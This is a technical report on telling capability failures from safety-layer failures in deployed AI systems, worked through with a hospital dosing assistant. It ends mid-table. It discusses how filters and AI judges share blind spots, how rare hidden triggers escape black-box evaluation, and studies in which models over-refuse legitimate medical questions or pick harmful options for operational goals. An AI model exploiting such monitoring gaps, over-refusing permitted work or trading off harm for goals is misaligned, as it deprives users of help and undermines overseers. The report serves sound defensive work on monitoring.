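# Telling capability failures from safety-layer failures when monitoring deployed AI systems

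## What can go wrong in a deployed AI system, and why the cause matters

A deployed AI system is a language model together with the instructions, filters and serving software that turn it into a product. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add tools, memory and human oversight to that list, and point out that a fault in any of these can undermine a capable model. Operators commonly run a monitor that samples the system's traffic and raises an alarm when answers get worse. Answers get worse for different reasons, which need different repairs but often look the same to the person reading the answers.

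The broadest division is between capability failures and safety-layer failures. A capability failure is a bad output that occurs because the system lacks the skill, knowledge or working components to do better. The safety layer is everything developers and operators add to keep outputs within policy. A safety-layer failure is a bad output that occurs because part of this layer let harm through, or blocked or weakened a legitimate answer.

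### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI medical assistant for the dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, for a 3 kg newborn. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a clinical assistant for hospitals with few resources, uses nearly the same question and rates a wrong dose as the most harmful output the system can produce.

The system first puts its system instructions, which the operator writes to set the assistant's role and limits, in front of the question. For instance, they may say that the assistant advises clinicians and does not prescribe. These instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them. *Aletheia*'s designers expect a small model to answer the dosing question anyway, so they enforce the limit in an input filter.

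A filter is a separate classifier that checks requests or responses and can block, replace or reroute them. *Aletheia* uses a simple word screen that runs before the software builds a prompt. It refuses five classes of request, most of them about doses. The screen requires both a request marker and a hazard marker, because screening for hazards alone would reject ordinary case notes that mention a drug and an amount. It made no mistakes on 21 test inputs, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show much about rare errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), written for a coding model, describes a learned filter in which a fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model rates how dangerous it is. OpenAI calls this a monitor, but it blocks traffic, so it counts as a filter here.

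If the question passes the input filter, the model drafts an answer. Safety training takes effect here, because it teaches the model itself to decline certain requests or soften its answers to them. An output filter then reads the draft and can block it, replace it or stop it partway. Either filter may instead trigger safety routing, which sends the flagged request to a different, often less capable, model, as OpenAI does with some high-risk cyber traffic. The nurse sees the final output.

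What a monitor detects depends on where it reads requests and responses. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a single-author working draft for internet engineers, calls this place the observation point. Suppose the model starts getting doses for newborns wrong and the output filter catches most of the errors. A monitor placed before the filter detects a rise in wrong doses, while one placed after it detects a rise in refusals, which may well lead its operator to look for an overcautious filter. For this sort of reason, the draft forbids comparing results from different observation points.

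### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for such chains of events long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

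In the hospital, the gap in the model's knowledge of newborn dosing is a fault, and it lies dormant until somebody asks about a newborn. The wrong number in the draft is an error. The failure occurs when that number reaches the nurse. If the output filter stops the draft, the nurse doesn't see the wrong dose, but the fault remains and the nurse still has no answer. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" mean that investigators have to infer the fault, because they can't identify it from the output alone.

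From here on, this report uses the order fault, error, failure, but usage varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard that reverses the first two steps, so that an error (possibly a human mistake) comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the software.

People can disagree about whether something is a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged, because it depends on what the system is for. *Aletheia* blocks dosing questions by design, so refusing the nurse is correct service. The same refusal would be a failure in an assistant that a hospital bought to answer dosing questions.

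Finding a fault takes two steps, detection and isolation, and isolation is the harder one. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines fault detection as determining which faults are present and when, and fault isolation as determining their kind and location. If a monitor reports a jump in refusals on the neonatal ward, it has detected a problem. To isolate the fault, the operator has to work out whether the filter, the model's training or the server caused it. The fault is isolable if the available observations are enough to do this.

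Some definitions of a fault ignore its cause. Gaikwad, for example, defines a fault by the indicator it shifts, so two faults that raise the refusal rate equally are equivalent. That is sensible for measuring how quickly a monitor raises an alarm, which is Gaikwad's purpose, but it doesn't help in choosing a repair.

### Six faults

The table lists six faults that can lie behind a bad answer from the medical assistant.

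| Fault | What happens | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | The model does not know the answer or cannot do the task | It states ten times the right dose for a newborn | Better training data, a drug reference to consult, a stronger model |
| Unrecognised harm | The model does not see that a request or action is harmful | It treats a poisoner's question as a routine consultation | Training on what makes such requests dangerous |
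| Unrefused harm | The model represents the harm and complies anyway | It warns that an amount could kill, then helps | Stronger safety training |
| Filter miss | The filter passes a harmful draft | The poisoner receives the answer | New examples for the filter, or a stricter threshold |
| Filter false alarm | The filter blocks or reroutes a legitimate request | The nurse gets a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | More context for the filter, or a looser threshold |
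| Serving defect | The software or hardware that runs the model corrupts, truncates or misroutes its work | A correct dose arrives without the interval between doses | A fix to the software or hardware |

Skill gaps and serving defects are capability causes. Unrefused harm, filter misses and filter false alarms are safety-layer causes. Researchers disagree about how to classify unrecognised harm, for reasons discussed below. Safety training can also go too far and make the model itself refuse a legitimate question. This safety-layer failure, called over-refusal, looks like a filter false alarm from outside, but fixing it means changing the model's training.

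### Harm let through and help withheld

A deployed AI system can produce bad outputs in two opposite ways, by letting harm through or by withholding or weakening legitimate help. Avižienis and colleagues described the same two errors in detection mechanisms generally, which can signal a loss of function that never happened or miss a real one. A stricter filter usually lets less harm through but blocks more legitimate help. On a deliberately hard set of user prompts, OpenAI's cyber filter caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in that group. OpenAI accepted this high share of false alarms in order to catch more, and neither figure describes ordinary traffic.

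It is tempting to blame safety for every harmful answer and capability for every useless one. Neither half of that holds up.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators of a tool in African primary care judged that 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations, and that clinicians appeared to have fully adopted the advice in 25 of those cases. That rate does not show what caused the errors. When a system gives a wrong dose, for example, the cause is often a skill gap, but a serving defect can also corrupt a correct number, and safety routing can send the question to a model that knows less. A model may also write something false despite knowing better. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models generated medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to see that the request was factually flawed,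 so teaching them more pharmacology would not have fixed the problem.

Now suppose someone who is not a nurse asks how to poison a relative with a sedative. If the assistant has an output filter and the user still gets the answer, at least two things have gone wrong. The model either failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway, and the filter passed the draft. The filter's failure is easier to establish. But if the operator repairs only the filter, the model's fault remains and can reach users again the next time the filter misses a harmful draft.

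The nurse's refusal has just as many possible sources. Words such as "dose" and "newborn" may have set off a filter. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models for healthcare, checks for this weakness with medically safe questions that use alarming words, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. The model itself may also have declined. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal on 10 of 610 mental health conversations, concentrated in questions about psychiatric medication and requests in a clinician's voice. An empty reply does not show whether the model or a filter withheld the answer.

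Even a refusal can come from a lack of capability. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave replies like "I cannot provide a response", which the paper attributes to the limits of a small model rather than to any policy the model was applying.

Rerouting makes the causes of failures even harder to tell apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sends requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) submitted 500 health questions from a public benchmark to Fable 5 during the first days of release. The system rerouted 243 of them and cut off its answers to another 21 partway through. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to Opus 4.8, while the same question about high blood pressure got a full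 answer from Fable 5.

These figures measure how often users lost the model they had chosen. Adiniaev and colleagues did not record the fallback model's answers, so the study does not show that those answers were worse. Nobody independently judged which questions were harmless. If the fallback model does give the nurse a poor answer, the cause is both a false alarm by the filter and a skill gap in a model that should never have received her question. The interrupted answers stop mid-sentence, so they look like a serving defect to anyone who overlooks the safety notice on the screen.

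### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Pan and colleagues observe that repairing an AI system may mean retraining the model or tightening a gate. Neither repair substitutes for the other. Suppose the input filter blocks the nurse's question, and the hospital's supplier decides that the model is too cautious and retrains it to be more willing. The filter still blocks her question, so it never reaches the model. *Aletheia* presents it as an advantage that its screen's refusals stay the same when someone retrains or replaces the model behind it. The retraining does change how the model treats dangerous requests that get past the filter, so the supplier may have paid for a training run that made the system less safe.

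The reverse mistake is at least as easy to make. For example, staff may complain about poor answers on newborn doses. The supplier sees in the logs that the filter reroutes many of these questions, so it loosens the filter. If the main model can't answer them correctly either, the nurse still gets wrong numbers, with weaker safeguards to keep an error from reaching the patient. Either change also requires more testing because, as Pan and colleagues stress, evidence about one configuration may not hold for the next.

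Misdiagnosing a failure can distort a capability measurement. On OpenAI's test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than closely related models. OpenAI attributes this to the model refusing or softening its answers on 30% of the test, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Reading the score as a lack of knowledge would have understated what the model could do, which is the more dangerous error when testing for hazardous knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

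Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues similarly about public policy that people who confuse bad data with a flawed system blame the wrong actors and reform the wrong thing. One of his examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that missed roughly two-thirds of cases at one medical centre. He attributes the misses to incomplete and inconsistently coded patient records rather than to the model's inference. He doesn't measure how much effort such mistakes waste, and he discusses data rather than filters, but he describes the same problem of people working to fix a part that wasn't broken.

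### Is failing to see harm a lack of skill or a lack of safety?

A request for help with poisoning someone is hard to spot when it reads like a medical consultation. Recognising it takes medical knowledge, which is the main reason to count unrecognised harm as a capability failure. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of high-risk medical requests, lists the required knowledge as pharmacology, toxicology, overdose management, contraindications and covert poisoning methods. A model without that knowledge cannot recognise the danger, however well its developers trained it to refuse.

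*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* also separates capability failures from safety failures. It tested eleven models on situations that change partway through, so that continuing the nominally safe action becomes a mistake. Ten models scored 100% on comprehension but still failed, which the paper classifies as a safety problem. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59%, and the paper classifies its failures separately, as limited by capability.

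*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, separates harms that greater capability alone would prevent from those it would not. It examines an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent planned the harmful action. If the agent caused the harm by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal, the study attributes the mistake to limited capability and excludes it, so that the remaining cases are safety limitations that better skills would not remove. This works well enough for clumsy agents, but it is less clear how to classify an agent that plans an action carefully and never sees what is wrong with it. The planning points to a safety problem, yet a more knowledgeable agent might have stopped.

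The case for the other side is that recognizing harm is part of what people want from a safe system. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, has an AI judge rate each response to an explicitly harmful request twice, once for whether it shows recognition of the harm and once for whether it refuses. Only a response that does both counts as safe. A "blind" refusal, which shows no sign of understanding why the request is harmful, doesn't count, because otherwise a degraded model that refuses indiscriminately could pass as safe. The method probably undercounts recognition, since a model may recognize the danger and refuse in one curt sentence, but the reasoning behind it is sound. It also fits how developers work, because safety training normally includes teaching a model which requests are dangerous.

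Neither classification is a mistake, but both require separating whether a model recognizes harm from what it does next, because the right fix depends on which one failed. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that many models chose harmful options to reach operational goals. It also had models and people rate the harm on a seven-point scale, where lower numbers mean more harm. Both groups' average ratings fell between about 1 and 3 for the harmful set and between about 3.6 and 5.2 for the harmless controls. The models could tell the difference, so teaching them what counts as harm would have been the wrong fix. Similarly, teaching more toxicology is the wrong fix for a model that already knows the toxicology but fails to connect it with the question it was asked.

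An older taxonomy of human-made faults, by Avižienis and colleagues, also gives this kind of fault its own category. It separates incompetence from accident because a complete taxonomy should not conceal lack of competence as a cause. The taxonomy was designed for engineers and operators, not models, but the same reason applies. From here on, this report classifies unrecognised harm as a separate fault, neither a capability failure nor a safety failure. Anyone who compares two published counts of capability failures should first check how unrecognised harm was classified in each.

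## What can be told apart in principle

Engineers who maintain circuits and industrial plants faced the hospital's problem long before language models existed. A system misbehaves, several parts could be responsible, and the engineers can observe only some of them. Their theory of fault isolation covers when observations are enough to identify the faulty part. Most of it applies to AI systems, though diagnosis is complicated by the mistakes that models and filters make even when nothing has broken.

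### Rival explanations for one failure

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a description of how each component normally behaves and an observation that conflicts with that description. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty while all the others are assumed normal, removes the conflict.

Reiter's example is a binary adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three one-digit numbers. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1. Suppose it returns 1 and 0 instead, so both digits are wrong. Three diagnoses fit. One gate feeds both outputs, and a fault there would explain both errors. Otherwise, the gate that produces the sum digit must be faulty, along with one of two gates on the way to the carry digit. The two digits aren't enough to choose between these diagnoses, but measuring the shared gate's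 output narrows them down. That output should be 1, so a reading of 0 means the shared gate is faulty, and a reading of 1 leaves the other two diagnoses.

Reiter finds diagnoses by way of conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working normally given what the investigator has observed. A diagnosis takes at least one component from every conflict set. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that his published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it.)

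The method gives different results for the two bad outputs in the hospital. For simplicity, we ignore the serving software and treat the assistant as a model followed by an output filter. When the nurse gets a refusal, the model and the filter can't both be working normally, so together they form one conflict set, and a fault in either explains the refusal. When the poisoner gets an answer, the model and the filter each form a separate conflict set. The only diagnosis is that the model failed and then the filter did too, so there is little point in arguing about which failure was the real cause.

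Reiter's logic treats each component as either normal or faulty, which fits a logic gate better than a filter. A filter that misses 10% of harmful drafts may still be working as its supplier promised. When a monitor sees a run of harmful answers, it is more useful to ask whether the model is writing harmful drafts more often or the filter is missing a larger share of them.

### Detectable faults and isolable faults

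Krysander and Frisk (2008), in *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis*, call a fault detectable if some observation is consistent with the fault and inconsistent with fault-free operation. Isolability has the same form. Write O(A) for the set of observations that the system could produce with fault A, and O(none) for those it could produce with no fault. Then:

- A is detectable if O(A) contains an observation that is not in O(none).
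- A is isolable from B if O(A) contains an observation that is not in O(B).

Detection is thus a special case of isolation, in which the rival explanation is that nothing is wrong.

Isolability may hold in only one direction, so Krysander and Frisk write their requirements as ordered pairs of faults. Suppose a monitor reads only the text of answers. A serving defect is isolable from a skill gap, such as missing medical knowledge, because the defect can produce a string of random characters, which the gap would not. The reverse doesn't hold, because a corrupted digit could produce any wrong dose that a skill gap could. Isolability requires only one distinguishing observation, so if that observation is rare, an isolable fault may go unidentified for months.

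Krysander and Frisk use a system of five linked quantities and four possible faults to illustrate how much diagnosis depends on sensors. Without sensors, none of the faults is detectable. A sensor on the fourth quantity makes two of them detectable, and a sensor on the first makes all four detectable. Separating the faults as far as possible takes at least two sensors, and five different pairs achieve this. Even then, two of the faults enter the system through the same equation, so no sensor on the five quantities can separate them. Sensors can also fail, and isolating sensor faults as well takes at least one more sensor, such as a second one on the first quantity.

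Monitoring a system for longer does not always make up for having too few sensors. Sampath and colleagues made this precise in 1995 for systems that move through a sequence of discrete events. They call a fault diagnosable if the events that follow it always reveal it within a bounded number of steps. The usual test, given in Schmidt's lecture notes from Çankaya University, looks for loops that the system could repeat indefinitely, with or without the fault, while producing the same visible events. The fault is diagnosable only if there are no such loops. A filter creates this kind of loop if it replaces blocked drafts with the same apology that the model uses for its own refusals, so the hospital could not tell from a year of these apologies whether the filter or the model was refusing the nurses.

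### Signatures of the six faults

A fault signature is the pattern of observations that a fault produces. The table gives the typical signature of each of the six faults when it leads to a bad output. The signatures are for a system whose filter looks for dangerous content but does not check medical accuracy. The matched task is a harmless question that requires the same knowledge as the original. The internal sign of harm comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

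| Fault | Final output | Draft before the filter | Filter score | Serving model | Harmless matched task | Internal sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Low | Main | Fails | No |
| Unrecognised harm | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Low | Main | Passes or fails | No |
| Unrefused harm | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Low | Main | Passes | Yes |
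| Filter miss | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Low | Main | Passes or fails | Yes or no |
| Filter false alarm | Refusal, or a weaker model's answer | Sound answer, or none | High | Main or fallback | Passes | No |
| Serving defect | Wrong, garbled or cut-off answer | Same as the final output, or sound | Low | Main, or the wrong model | Passes on most tries | No |

Someone who sees only the final output can sort the six faults into at most two groups. Unrecognised harm, unrefused harm and filter misses all appear as a harmful answer. Skill gaps and serving defects both appear as a wrong answer, as does a filter false alarm if the fallback model gets the question wrong. The two groups can also overlap, because a wrong answer about a drug dose can be as dangerous as instructions for poisoning someone.

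Reading the draft separates a filter false alarm from over-refusal. With a false alarm, the draft is a sound answer or there is no draft at all, whereas with over-refusal the draft is itself a refusal. The identity of the serving model shows whether a poor answer came from the main model or a fallback. The matched task separates a skill gap, which should cause repeated failures, from a serving defect, which may come and go with the server. The filter score matters most when it contradicts the outcome. If the score was high and the harmful draft still went out, the filter worked but the software failed to act on the score.

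Only the last column separates unrecognised harm from unrefused harm. They resemble the two faults that share an equation in Krysander and Frisk's example, because both enter the system through the draft and appear together in every later measurement. A filter miss can't be separated from both of them, because it never produces a harmful answer on its own.

Krysander and Frisk caution that their method gives best-case results. The table also gives best-case results because it treats every column as accurate, although probes can give wrong readings of models and filters can give odd scores.

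### Which rate has changed

Because one harmful answer implicates both the model and the filter, a monitor has to work with rates. Let d be the share of requests for which the model drafts something harmful, m the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and f the share of harmless drafts that it blocks by mistake. The share of requests that end in a harmful answer, the emitted harm, is

e = dm

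and the share on which the filter triggers is

t = d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f.

Suppose the hospital finds that e is 0.2% and t is 2.78%. It has two equations for three unknowns, and very different systems fit them.

| Per 100,000 requests | Weaker model, better filter | Better model, weaker filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | d = 2%, m = 10%, f = 1% | d = 0.4%, m = 50%, f ≈ 2.59% |
| Harmful drafts | 2,000 | 400 |
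| Harmful answers emitted | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful drafts blocked | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmless drafts blocked | 980 | 2,580 |
| All blocks | 2,780 | 2,780 |

The first hospital should probably start with safety training. The second hospital's filter misses half of what it should catch, and more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The two observed rates can't distinguish these hospitals. They show only that d is between 0.2%, if the filter misses everything, and 2.98%, if it never raises a false alarm.

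A third measurement closes the gap. The operator sends the system requests that are known to be harmless and counts how many of them the filter blocks, which gives f. Adding the two equations makes m drop out, leaving t + e = d + (1 − d)f, so

d = (t + e − f)/(1 − f).

If f turns out to be 1%, d is 2%, and m, which is e/d, is 10%.

The answer is sensitive to f. With 1,000 test requests and 10 false alarms, sampling error leaves d between about 1.4% and 2.6%, and it takes 10,000 requests to narrow that to between 1.8% and 2.2%. A bigger danger is that the test requests may be less likely to cause false alarms than real ones. If the false alarm rate on real nurses' questions is 2%, the true d is 1% and the filter misses 20% of harmful drafts, twice what the tests implied.

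Changes are easier to interpret than levels. For example, emitted harm at the first hospital would double to 0.4% if the model got worse and d rose to 4%, or if the filter got worse and m rose to 20%. In the first case, the filter would have more to catch, and its trigger rate would rise to 4.56%. In the second, it would catch less, and the trigger rate would fall to 2.58%. A rise in f alone would raise the trigger rate without changing emitted harm. These three changes can be isolated from one another if only one has happened, and Krysander and Frisk also restrict their analysis to single faults. An update that raised m to 20% and f to about 3% would produce the same two figures as the rise in d to 4%.

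A rise in d doesn't prove that the model has changed, because more poisoners may have started asking. Sending a fixed set of requests every week helps separate a change in the model from a change in its users.

### Judges make mistakes too

Everything so far assumes that the hospital knows e, which requires someone to recognise harmful answers. At scale, this is usually the job of an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a simple relation between the share of outputs a judge flags and the true failure rate. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the sound answers, it flags a total share of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true failure rate. A small set of outputs with trusted labels provides estimates of TPR and FPR.

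When harms are rare, correcting for the judge's errors changes the estimate a lot. If 0.2% of emitted answers are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1.18% of answers, almost six times the true rate. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the 0.2%, but one who thinks the judge wrongly flags 1.1% instead of 1% will estimate 0.09%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, combining a small set of expert labels with a much larger pool of judge labels.

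Both methods need trustworthy labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge against fallible people measures its agreement with them, which may differ from its accuracy. The operator can correct for this if they know the people's error rates and those errors are independent of the judge's.

Error rates that are accurate for one batch of outputs may also be wrong for the next. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three AI judges that graded agents working on the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and caution that length may not have caused the drop. In their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, correcting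 every agent's results with the same two error rates never recovered the right ranking in 250 attempts. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not solve the problem in general, because on cases the judge usually gets wrong, the majority is wrong even more often.

If an update makes the assistant's answers longer, the measured rate of harm can change because the judge has become less accurate, even though the model and the filter have stayed the same.

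### What a second imperfect test adds

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests that have no perfect reference. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that they could sometimes use the results of two imperfect tests together to estimate the error rates of both, without knowing who was ill.

If everyone in one population takes both tests, each person is positive on both, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. The shares of people in these four groups add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Three shares can't determine the five unknowns, which are the disease rate and each test's false-positive and false-negative rates. A second population adds three more independent shares but only one more unknown, its own disease rate, provided that each test has the same error rates in both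 populations. There are then six independent shares and six unknowns.

The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, since otherwise the second adds no information. Hui and Walter rule out a mirror-image solution, in which the ill and the healthy swap places, by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. The most demanding assumption is that the two tests err independently. Among people who are ill, one test must be no more likely to miss those the other test misses than those it detects. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists equal error rates and independent errors among the assumptions that define the Hui–Walter approach.

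Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. It estimated disease rates of 2.7% and 71.7%, and that the standard test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is good, though the patients came from the same sanatorium study and the comparison covers only missed cases. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and both of their tests were skin tests.

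In the hospital, the filter could be one test and an AI judge the other, with requests from staff and from a public website as the two populations. Both tests would have to run on every draft, including those the filter blocked, so an operator who sees only final outputs can't use the method. The equal-error assumption is doubtful because staff mention lethal doses for good reasons, and the filter may well raise more false alarms on their questions than on the public's.

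Another solution is to add a third test. Three tests on one population give seven independent counts for seven unknowns, and Ameur and colleagues prove that three AI judges are enough to recover the true success rate without any human labels. The proof again requires that the judges err independently, and that each is better than chance.

### Blind spots in common

A filter and an AI judge are likely to miss some of the same things. Both may be language models trained on similar examples, so a poisoning request that reads like a medical consultation can get past both.

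When the filter and the judge miss the same harmful drafts, the Hui–Walter method underestimates both their miss rates and the share of drafts that are harmful. Suppose that 2% of drafts are harmful, that the filter and the judge each miss 10% of those, and that neither raises false alarms. If their misses are independent, the judge catches 90% of the harmful drafts that get past the filter, and the method recovers the true rates. If they miss exactly the same drafts, the method can't distinguish those drafts from harmless ones, so it estimates that neither test misses anything and that 1.8% of drafts are harmful. In that case, a judge that reads only the final outputs also finds no harmful ones. If the two share half of their misses, the filter's miss rate appears to be 5.6%. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent errors affect such estimates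 in medicine.

Judges seem to share errors in practice. Ameur and colleagues report an analysis of public data that found substantial dependence among AI judges, including two built on the same underlying model, even after controlling for the true outcome and the length of the run. Repeated judgments from one judge aren't independent tests either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) builds a statistical model for correlated repeated judgments. It also describes raising error rates without changing the model by removing the reference answer from a judge's prompt, so that the judge has to solve the problem itself. A judge that has to work out newborn doses from memory can easily have the same skill gap as the assistant.

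The operator can't measure the dependence between judges from the judgments it distorts. Ameur and colleagues say a bound on it has to come from outside, for instance from human labels, and they recommend random human audits whenever there is a budget for them. The evaluator fixes each case's chance of human review in advance and weights the reviewed cases accordingly. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the statistical model that fills in the unreviewed cases is wrong. In their simulations, the average error of the three-judge method grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent, while an audit of 10% of cases kept it below one point.

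Those simulations concern how often agents complete tasks, and an error of half a percentage point is small for a success rate near one half. The same error would be more than twice the rate of emitted harm in the hospital example, so a hospital would need a much larger audit. It would be more efficient to concentrate review on outputs that the filter or the judge scored as suspicious. But every other output must still have some chance of being reviewed, because those outputs include the harmful ones that both the filter and the judge missed.

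### Limits of watching outputs alone

A monitor that sees only outputs cannot distinguish some faults, however many outputs it collects. By a standard result in statistics, the best possible guess between two equally likely explanations is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of observations under the two explanations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse it produce the same outputs with the same frequency, TV is 0 for any number of outputs, and the best guess is wrong half the time.

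*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses this result to prove limits on testing a model before deployment. It considers two models, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in the tests and common in use. If the tests contain no trigger, both models give the same answers, so any estimate of the risk must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 10% of real ones, and the unsafe model always fails on them. After 1,000 random tests, the expected error in the estimated failure rate is still at least 2.3 percentage points in the worst case. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including even one trigger.

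An evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers faces a much weaker bound, which shrinks as the trigger gets rarer. Srivastava shows that such an evaluator can also miss behaviour that is common in use, but only by assuming that somebody has hidden the trigger with cryptography. This assumption models sabotage reasonably well but an ordinary skill gap poorly.

He also shows that a probe inside the model can overcome the limit. With a perfect probe, about 39,500 samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within five points with 95% confidence. A probe of half that quality needs four times as many. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the evaluator using it may also sample real traffic, while the black-box evaluator may not.

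A monitor on a deployed system reads real traffic, so the gap between test inputs and real ones is less of a problem for it. Srivastava's results also concern the size of a risk and don't directly address its cause. The argument from two systems that look the same from outside still applies. Collecting more data can reveal a rare output that distinguishes the two systems, but it doesn't help if no such output exists.

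An operator who sees only final outputs can still choose some of the inputs and change how refusals look. Suppose the hospital sends its assistant 1,000 requests that are known to be harmful, and 20 of them get harmful answers. The model may have complied with 20% of the requests and the filter missed 10% of the resulting drafts, or the model may have complied with 4% and the filter missed half. If the model and the filter refuse in the same words, the operator can't tell which happened. If the filter had its own refusal message, the operator could count the drafts it blocked, which would be 180 in the first case and 20 in the second. The operator also needs the separate message when testing with harmless requests, because without it the model's over-refusals would be counted as false alarms by the filter. Even with the separate message, the operator would not know whether the model had recognised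 the harm in the drafts it wrote.

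## What the text of an answer reveals

The calculations above use only the number of refusals and harmful answers. The wording of the answers adds information because many refusals include a reason. If the assistant tells the nurse that it has no reliable dosing data for newborns, the operator will probably look for a skill gap. If it tells her that dosing advice could endanger a patient, the operator will look at the safety layer. But many refusals are closer to "I can't help with that", where "can't" may mean either inability or policy.

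### Cannot and should not

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), a large early attempt to separate the two meanings, divides refusals into two groups. A "should not" refusal is based on a rule, such as a law, somebody's privacy or the developer's instructions. A "cannot" refusal is based on a limit, such as a missing skill, missing information or the inability to produce images. The full taxonomy has 16 categories.

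The refusals came from public training datasets and chat logs. GPT-4o proposed labels for 8,650 of them, and one person checked each. Four people then labelled 501 of these refusals independently, without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions.

Von Recum and colleagues originally wanted to assign every refusal to exactly one category, but found that a request can give a model several grounds for refusing. For example, a text-only model asked for a gruesome picture could refuse because it cannot make pictures or because the content is inappropriate. They therefore let annotators choose several categories, and more than a quarter of the 8,650 refusals received at least two.

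This overlap matters when choosing a repair. The hospital's assistant may not know the newborn dose and may also have instructions not to prescribe. If it mentions only the instructions, the operator may remove them, and the assistant may then tell the nurse the wrong dose.

The four annotators agreed only moderately. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These scores are below the study's threshold of 0.67 for sufficient agreement. All four annotators chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and they used four or more categories between them for another 10%.

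Part of the disagreement comes from the sample, which favoured unusual refusals over typical ones. Another part comes from models often refusing in one short sentence without explaining why, so the annotators had to infer the reason from the request, as any monitor would.

Automatic classifiers had similar trouble. The best, a small classifier that works on a numerical summary of the text, matched the annotators' majority choice 52.5% of the time. Mistral Large, the best of the general-purpose language models, scored 52.1%, and guessing would score about 6%. The small classifier's main advantage is its price. It costs roughly half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with $10 for GPT-4o.

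A monitor that only needs to separate inability from policy should do better than this, because many of the common confusions were between categories in the same group, such as information too recent for the model and information missing from its training data for other reasons. But these scores don't account for refusals based on developers' instructions. Public datasets rarely include those instructions, so the researchers dropped such refusals when training the classifiers. The hospital's assistant, if instructed not to prescribe, would probably produce many of them.

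### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used fewer categories and stricter rules. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models from six developers and classified the main reason in each refusal. Phrases like "As an AI" didn't count as a reason. If a refusal gave several reasons, they chose the one closest to the words that declined the request.

The models declined 77% of the time, which produced 2,461 refusals.

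| Stated reason | What it refers to | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70.2% |
| None | The model declines without explaining | 23.0% |
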